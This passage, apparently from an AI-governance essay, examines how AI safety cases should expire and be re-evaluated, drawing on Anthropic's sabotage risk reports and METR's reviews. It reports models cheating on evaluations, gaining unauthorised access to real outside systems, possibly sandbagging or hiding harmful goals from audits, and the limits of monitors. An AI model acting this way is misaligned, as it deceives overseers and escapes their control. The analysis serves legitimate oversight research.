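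Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although compute may still be the most important resource for research. A fixed compute limit therefore becomes more lenient every year, as the same compute produces more capable models. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* adds that different uses of compute don't contribute equally to capabilities, and that models also gain capabilities after training from tools such as web search. Epoch AI still sees advantages in compute limits but suggests reviewing them periodically.

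Anthropic's fivefold condition partly avoids this problem, because for pretraining it covers any gain *equivalent* to a fivefold increase. But someone then has to measure the gain. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers often express it as "perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes using it to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards.

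Kaplan's article is mainly a reply to this proposal. It accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it for limits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

- Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
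- A developer can make the number look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- Limiting only pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice this trick, but might disagree about subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into units. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

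For a safety case, loss works best as an early trigger, because a developer can measure it when pretraining ends, while there is still time to plan tests of the finished model. If loss falls unexpectedly far, that is a good reason to end the old case. A small fall doesn't justify extending the case, because reinforcement learning may still add a lot of capability. Kaplan recommends also tracking the finished model's overall capability, how much it speeds up AI research, and its ability to evade monitoring, which is the most relevant of these measures to both premises.

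Larsen and colleagues also warn that if researchers keep finding better algorithms while a limit prevents the company from using them, ability may jump when the limit ends. The same could happen if a developer stops releasing models because its safety case has expired. The developer's next safety case shouldn't assume that the next model will continue the old trend.

### Calculating an expiry date

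A developer can estimate how long its evidence will last from the model's time horizon. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *H0* is the horizon the developer measured.
- *H\** is the horizon at which the incapability premise would no longer be acceptable.
- *e* is the elicitation error, the factor by which the true horizon might exceed the measured one.
- *T* is the doubling time, in months.
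- *L* is the number of months the developer needs to respond.

The true horizon may already be *e* × *H0*. It has to double log₂(*H\** ÷ (*e* × *H0*)) times to reach the dangerous level, and each doubling takes *T* months. Subtracting the response time gives the number of months for which the case is valid:

*t* = *T* × log₂(*H\** ÷ (*e* × *H0*)) − *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the measured horizon is 10 hours and the dangerous level is 80. That is three doublings away. The answer depends mostly on the safety margins:

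| Assumptions, each added to the last | Months valid |
|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months, no margins | 12 |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 9 |
| True horizon might be twice the measured one | 6 |
| Three months needed to respond | 3 |

None of these margins is extreme, but together they cut the lifetime of the case from a year to three months.

The expiry period should run from the day the evidence ends, not the day the developer publishes the case. Anthropic stopped collecting most of its evidence for the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finalised the report on 26 October. If the three-month case had the same delay, more than two of its three months would pass before anyone could use it. Anthropic's August 2026 report had a shorter delay, covering events up to 15 July, though Mowshowitz considers even that quite a long gap now.

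Developers can easily underestimate the response time. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of review, with six people working about a day a week. Anthropic's pilot exercise took about six months. If renewing the invented case took six months and the developer could do nothing else in the meantime, *t* would be zero. The developer can shorten the response time by preparing a simpler measure it can apply within days, such as withdrawing the model's access to sensitive systems.

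The doubling time is hard to predict because it can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This shows how quickly an expiry date based on an old trend can become unsafe, though it doesn't mean that time horizons now double seven times as fast. With a seven-month doubling time, close to the pace from 2019 through 2025, the invented case without margins would last 21 months instead of 12.

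The doubling time also depends on what the case covers. A four-month doubling time describes successive new models. If the case covers one fixed model, its ability grows only through better tools, prompts and elicitation, so the developer should estimate that growth separately. But such a case expires when the developer replaces the model.

The most important choice is the dangerous level, *H\**, which depends on both the length of the harmful plan and the chance of success the developer can accept. On a curve like GPT-5's, a model with a 10-hour horizon has about a 16% chance of completing a typical 80-hour task. Setting *H\** at 80 hours means accepting up to a 50% chance that the model completes such a task. If the developer can accept only 5%, the horizon has to stay below about two hours, so the invented case would have expired well before it was written.

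For some pathways, no task length would be safe, because a single mistaken change can cause severe damage. Barrett and colleagues give two examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Causing this damage took only access to an important system whose ordinary checks failed, not a long plan or any skill at hiding. For one-off harms like these, a developer should make the case expire when the model gains such access or when the checks weaken.

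### What a single release can do to the date

The formula assumes steady growth, but abilities often improve in jumps. In the three-month case, the true horizon might already be 20 hours. If a new release doubled it to 40 hours, only the three months the developer needs to respond would remain, so the safety case would expire that day. A release that doubled it twice would immediately bring it to the dangerous level of 80 hours, regardless of the date.

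Mythos Preview shows that such jumps happen. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* describes its gain as more than eight months of progress in two. If time horizons normally doubled every four months and grew in step with this gain, they would have doubled at least twice in those two months. But the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend. Anthropic's capability index had risen by about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend line, or less than a month ahead. An expiry date based on the trend would have worked well for Opus 4.7 and badly for Mythos Preview, and the developer couldn't have known which to expect without testing the model.

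The same numbers can provide a threshold as well as a date:

measured horizon at expiry = *H\** ÷ (*e* × 2^(*L* ÷ *T*)) = 80 ÷ (2 × 2) = 20 hours

The invented case should therefore expire after three months or when the measured horizon reaches 20 hours, whichever comes first. But in May 2026 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A developer using that version of the tests would have had to set the threshold at 16 hours, which the model would reach after about two months at the assumed pace. METR has since added longer tasks, but a threshold still has to be within the range that the test can measure.

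### Keeping a case current

Expiry conditions limit how long an outdated safety case can cause harm, but they don't keep the case up to date before it expires. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes doing this with a partly automated system that links the case's claims to regular measurements, an idea taken from the driverless-car industry. When a measurement leaves its permitted range, the system identifies the affected claims, and people then revise the argument.

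For example, a developer might link the claim that its monitor catches most sabotage to a weekly test with 100 planted attacks. If the monitor normally catches 80, a week in which it catches 55 would immediately put the claim in doubt, along with every pathway that relies on it. Regular tests suit claims about monitoring and access, which developers can measure often and easily. They are less suited to the claim that a model has no steady harmful goal, since a week without suspicious behaviour is very weak evidence. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates can't fix an argument that was wrong from the start.

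The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have misunderstood what a safety case is for. They think it should follow a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for focusing on a "deployment window", which they say leads developers to argue that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also cite an old complaint about safety cases that become "shelf-ware", documents nobody uses once they are complete.

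This criticism applies to any expiry condition that takes effect only after training. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for instance, that managers should consider the risks of less readable reasoning before developing an architecture that uses it. In the pilot report's table, the condition on less readable reasoning and the limit on reinforcement learning can both affect decisions that early. The developer could ask for a draft of the new safety case before approving the training run, while the design is still fairly easy to change.

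Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the argument should suit the particular system. A fixed expiry condition is compatible with this, since it sets when the developer has to reconsider its argument and leaves open what the new argument should contain.

### Ending the case when either premise weakens

The two premises need separate expiry conditions, and the whole case should end as soon as either premise expires. If the incapability premise would last three months and the incoherence premise twelve, the case lasts three months. Without this rule, a developer that loses one premise will be tempted to rely on the other, just when the other has become less likely to be true.

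Suppose that after two months, a model completes 8% of sabotage tasks unnoticed, when the safety case allows only 5%. This result also weakens the evidence from audits that found no steady harmful goal, since those audits were reassuring partly because the model seemed unable to hide one. To continue on the incoherence premise alone, the developer needs evidence that would still count if the model were good at hiding. For example, it could repeat its model organism trials with models trained to conceal a harmful goal at the new level of skill, without telling the auditors which models these are.

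The incapability premise can't replace the incoherence premise either, because the developer chose the 5% limit on the assumption that attempts would be rare. In the earlier example, ten million runs a month produced ten attempts, so a 5% success rate meant one completed act every two months. If auditors discover a drive that appears in one run in a thousand, there will be 10,000 attempts a month, and the same success rate will mean 500 completed acts. A model with a steady goal also has a reason to sandbag, so the developer would need to repeat its ability tests with stronger elicitation before relying on them.

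Anthropic's pilot report includes part of this connection. If a new assessment of Opus 4's abilities cast doubt on whether the audit could withstand deliberate deception, it would undermine the claim that the audit could identify dangerous goals. A developer can make the rule stricter by having both premises expire automatically after a single result, such as a rise in covert capability.

With the invented figures used so far, the expiry clause of a safety case might read:

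"This case expires three months after its evidence cutoff. It expires earlier if any of the following occurs:

- The measured time horizon reaches 16 hours, or a scheduled measurement is more than two weeks late.
- The model completes 5% or more of the sabotage tasks unnoticed, either overall or among the attempts it chooses to make.
- Misaligned acts from unrelated tasks favour the same outcome more often than chance and opportunity would explain.
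- We deploy a new model, give this one shared memory or new access to critical systems, or adopt a design that reasons outside readable text.
- The monitor's coverage or catch rate falls below the level stated in this case.

If one premise expires, the other cannot support continued use without a new case and separate evidence."

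## Deciding when to re-evaluate, and what happened when developers did

An expiry condition has no effect unless somebody with the authority to act notices that it has occurred. Triggers depend on people even more, because they require a developer to re-examine its safety case, and a developer in a hurry can usually find a reason to postpone that. The safety case should therefore include a written procedure for handling triggers. Anthropic's reassessments of its own models since October 2025 show where such a procedure is most likely to fail.

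### Handling a trigger

Every trigger should have a named owner who sees the relevant data in their ordinary work. The evaluation team can watch test scores, the security team access, and whoever runs deployment the addition of new tools or memory. Harmful actions are harder to watch for, because automated monitors do most of the reading. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week, after two rounds of automatic filtering. The second round cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. If the first round catches 80% of harmful acts and the second keeps 40% of those, staff can see at most 32%. The owner needs to know that figure to judge how much it means when staff find no harmful acts in a given week.

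Someone should also follow incidents at other companies. Events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its old records and find that its own models had attacked real systems.

Any employee should be able to declare a trigger, and the people who want to launch the model should not be able to cancel it alone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows why. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job came mainly from a survey of 16 staff. At first, three said the model would likely be able to do the job within three months, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, leaving no one who thought it could do the job within three months. The five may have misread the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Under a stricter procedure, the original answers would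 have counted as a trigger, and the follow-up would have been part of the re-evaluation.

Some activity should stop before anyone knows the explanation. How much depends on the trigger:

| Trigger | What stops at once | What the developer re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's catch rate falls below the stated level | Long unattended runs and new permissions | Monitor tests, then the analysis of every pathway that relies on monitoring |
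| The model completes too many sabotage tasks unnoticed | Its access to critical systems | Ability tests with stronger elicitation, and any audit that assumed the model couldn't hide a goal |
| The model attacks or deceives an outsider | Similar tasks, for all models with similar training | Replays of the incident, a search of old records, and earlier cases that relied on a clean record |
| Staff want to add shared memory or a powerful tool | The addition itself | Audits with the new memory or tool in place |

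The developer can often keep working by going back to an older model, if that model's own safety case still holds. It may not, because safety cases often rely on one another. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on experience with Opus 4.5, and its case for Mythos Preview relied partly on experience with Opus 4.6. An incident discovered late can therefore weaken several cases at once.

The procedure also needs a deadline. If the re-evaluation is unfinished after, say, 30 days, the case should expire. Otherwise the developer can leave a trigger unresolved for months while people go on using the model.

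At least one reviewer should come from outside the company. In the pilot review, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because both premises depended on that reasoning being an accurate record of the model's thinking. Someone other than the developer's management should also be able to order a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, can order reviews of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not order one for the August report.

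A replacement for an expired premise must hold even if that premise is false, and the developer must already have tested it. If the incapability premise expires, for example, the developer could rely on restricted access and monitoring, but only after testing them against attackers at least as skilled as the model might now be. If the incoherence premise expires, the developer could require human approval for the acts that a pathway needs. A promise to build better safeguards later is not a replacement. In August, Anthropic wrote that further mitigation of code backdoors should be possible and that it would invest in this if required. Mowshowitz asked when it would be required and what exactly Anthropic would then do.

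### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Main models | Rating of the risk | Support that gained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | (First assessment) |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | The alignment audit and similarity to Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Monitoring, security and limited release |
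| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | The chance of catching at least one of several attempts |

The October 2025 conclusion covered Opus 4 and 4.1, but not Anthropic's newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already out when the report was published. Based on unpublished information about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, METR agreed that the report's scope included Opus 4.1, but other readers had to rely on METR's judgment. Extending the conclusion to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 would have required new evidence for both premises.

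METR accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but had more doubts about the other two claims. It thought the model could be doing simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, which the audit and the monitors might not reveal. METR also disagreed that sandbagging would serve few purposes, since a misaligned model might sandbag to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. It still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3.

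By February, Anthropic could no longer rely so heavily on its models' incapability. It had committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid difficult, subjective judgements about whether each one had crossed a threshold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic supported the incoherence premise with the audit, its training methods and the lack of warning signs from Opus 4.5. It narrowed the incapability premise to the claims that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the audit and could not easily carry out ambitious plans under the existing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument from Opus 4.5 works only if the earlier model is similar to the new one and not dramatically less capable.

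METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but its verdicts on the individual claims were less favourable:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's verdict | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Agree | Sufficient |
| The audit found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit | Uncertain | Significant issues |
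| Limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Agree | Significant issues |

The uncertain claim matters most, because without it the audit's clean result is much less reassuring. METR expected models to recognise many of the audit's scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour the audit had not caught. For instance, while measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods for the two models were not identical. Such cheating is only weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but it suggested that the audit might have missed other things. METR therefore only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low for the three pathways it thought relied too much on the audit: diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and sabotage of government decisions.

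METR also pointed out that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim about goals. Without such a limit, Anthropic would never have to reconsider the incoherence premise, however many incidents occurred.

In April, the larger jump to Mythos Preview led Anthropic to give less weight to its experience with earlier models. It still believed that the model had no dangerous coherent goals, but it had largely given up the strict version of the incapability premise. Its argument now relied more on monitoring and security. Limiting release to a small group of customers also helped, because it let Anthropic leave out the pathways that depend on outside use and examine six instead of eight.

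The April update also reported errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think they posed significant risks at this level of capability, but said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days after publication, it corrected the update to make clear that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A correction like that should itself trigger a re-evaluation when the argument depends so heavily on monitoring.

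In August, Anthropic's formula still gave a very low risk. According to Mowshowitz, the company chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz thought "very low" had been hard to justify on paper, since Anthropic rated one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its components. He was inclined to call the risk "medium". The incoherence premise had also lost some support. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* interprets the intrusion into Hugging Face as having made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would not arise without deliberate training.

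Anthropic says it expects to publish a company-wide risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. New models come out between reports. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of limited information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. This assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, not the incoherence premise.

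### Weeks of use without a major incident

METR was also more confident in the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability (METR, 2026).

The lack of demonstrations is fairly good evidence about ordinary skills, because many users try to get the most out of a new model and tend to publicise what they find. The lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, because incidents can take a long time to discover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers discover half of all serious incidents within six months. They would then discover only about 10% within four weeks. If a reviewer thought there was a 20% chance that an incident had occurred on the day of release, four weeks without a discovery should lower that to only about 18%.

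Evidence from weeks of public use is also unavailable when the developer most needs it, before deciding whether to release a model. METR could use this evidence because its review of Opus 4.6 began after the launch. Developers never get it for models they keep inside the company.

A developer can get some of this evidence from a limited trial, with fewer users and restricted permissions. But a small trial provides little evidence about rare drives. A drive that appears in one run in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 runs. Experience with an earlier model can provide the missing evidence only if the two models are similar enough. METR doubted that even Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were, because the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large.

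### Incidents that Anthropic found late

A clean record also depends on how well the developer has searched it. Anthropic gives the following dates for its four cybersecurity incidents:

- In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.
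- In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed. The January incident was among them.
- On 9 September, it published its assessment of all four.

Anthropic therefore took about seven months to find the January incident. In that time it published the Opus 4.6 report, the February company-wide report and the Mythos Preview update, and METR finished its review of Opus 4.6. METR's review included a list of clearly misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6, and the January incident would have been more serious than most of the examples on it. The incident does not contradict METR's remark about public use, since it happened before release and with the cyber safeguards off.

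Regular expiry dates would not have solved the problem. A three-month case written in February would have come up for renewal in May and relied on the same incomplete record. Each renewal should therefore include a fresh search of old transcripts with the best monitor available. Anthropic's experience also shows that a quick search can be enough to declare a trigger but not to close one. It chose a fast method to disclose the incidents quickly, and that method missed one of the four. Only the much broader search described earlier gave Anthropic good reason to think it had missed nothing else as severe.

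Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Earlier system cards had described both tendencies, but Anthropic had not yet found out what they had led its models to do. When an audit reveals a new tendency of this kind, the developer should immediately search its existing records for consequences.

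Safeguards can also fail for months without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic's February report had listed such filters among the protections for its more capable models. According to Mowshowitz, in August the company retroactively changed a February rating in the report's section on biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". That section is separate from the misalignment argument, but monitoring for sabotage could fail in the same way. A simple precaution is to send a harmless test message through every route each day and raise an alarm if the safeguard does not respond.

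### Reviews before internal use

Most of the pathways in Anthropic's reports run through its own systems, so the danger can begin as soon as staff start using a model. A review just before public release comes too late for these pathways, and an internal-only model would never get one. Anthropic now holds a formal review before wide internal use. It began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in places that had better controls.

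Mowshowitz welcomes this step but finds the review thin. It is much shorter than the review before a public release, and for Model 2 it consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training), but both premises are about the final version, which can behave differently. Mowshowitz suggests that if internal use is the greater danger, the main review should come before it.

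Anthropic has reason to keep the review short, since staff want the new model for their own research and a full assessment takes months. One compromise is to split the review. Before anyone uses the model widely, the developer could repeat a few decisive tests on the final version, such as the test for covert sabotage under the current monitor, and confirm that the monitor covers every place where the model will run. The full review could follow while access stays limited. This works only if the limits stay until the full review is complete, rather than ending on a date that the research teams have already planned around.

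Model 2 also shows why a developer shouldn't use one general score to decide how thorough a review should be. On Anthropic's capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past work, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. A developer that relied only on the index to trigger reviews would have treated Model 2 as a minor update.

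### Changing a threshold after reaching it

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic reworded two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. One is for AI that automates AI research, and the other is for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. The new weapons wording worries him more, because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and a model might help in other ways.

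More broadly, he expects that if a model reaches a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects they will probably act as though it had crossed. He thinks the companies' recent decisions have mostly been good, but the original idea was to agree in advance what a company would do if a model crossed a threshold. A company that decides each case on its merits has not made that kind of commitment, and it will be under the most pressure to rationalise just before a release.

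Outside reviewers may also disagree with a developer about whether a model has reached the threshold. For AI research, the threshold is automation doubling the pace of progress, which Anthropic regards as a possible early warning. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is late for an early warning, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime.

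A developer can also weaken its commitments by dropping a condition. According to the table in the pilot report, the case could fail if another AI developer used Claude at scale. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use the model, but it no longer listed the condition. METR rated this a significant issue because safeguards at another company might be less thorough. The Mythos Preview update had no such table. Anthropic wrote only that it was likely to redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the overall risk, which leaves Anthropic to decide each time whether its case needs re-evaluation.

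There is a good argument for letting developers be somewhat flexible about thresholds, because they write them before they understand the models that will reach them, and a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz accepts that a company should be able to relax a rule when it has good evidence. If it could never do so, it would avoid making strict rules. A model can also cross a threshold by chance. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model completes 11 of 200 sabotage tasks unnoticed, or 5.5%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%, so the developer might reasonably want to run more tests.

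Flexibility does the least damage if the developer responds first and revises the rule afterwards. In this example, it would restrict the model's access as soon as the score came in at 5.5%, then run more tests. If it later concluded that the 5% limit was wrong, it would publish the result under both the old and new limits and have a reviewer with no stake in the release approve the change. The new limit would apply only to later models, so the developer would still face the consequences of having set the wrong one. This matters because a rule that the developer can change without consequences gives little protection. Facing those consequences also gives the developer a reason to decide in advance how many tests it will run and how it will treat borderline scores.

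### Other developers, and doubts among staff

In August, OpenAI slowed down Astra before release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic kept Model 2 internal but, as Axios reported, did not slow its development broadly. Both decisions limited what the public could use, but neither necessarily reduced the risk from the companies' own use of their models.

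Google DeepMind has relied more on a schedule, testing its models at intervals and setting alert thresholds below the dangerous levels. It has also had outside researchers review a safety case about scheming. A schedule works without anyone having to declare a trigger, but it can miss a jump in capability between tests. A review of one safety case does not carry over to the next model.

METR's assessment of rogue deployments covered internal models from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A shared assessment makes it harder for each company to choose the tests that suit it, but it is slow and leaves things out. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) notes that METR studied the period from 16 February to 16 March, published on 19 May, and excluded indirect ways AI might undermine human control. Even at publication, a company that used the result to support its own safety case would have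 been relying on evidence two months old.

A developer's staff may notice problems long before they appear in a formal report. During the pilot review, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. But an employee can think a model is unsafe without believing that the company has broken its policy, so a lack of such reports doesn't mean that staff had no concerns. A developer could instead poll its technical staff anonymously before each wide internal deployment and treat a set level of doubt as a trigger for re-evaluation, though the survey about Opus 4.6 showed that it would have to count their first answers.
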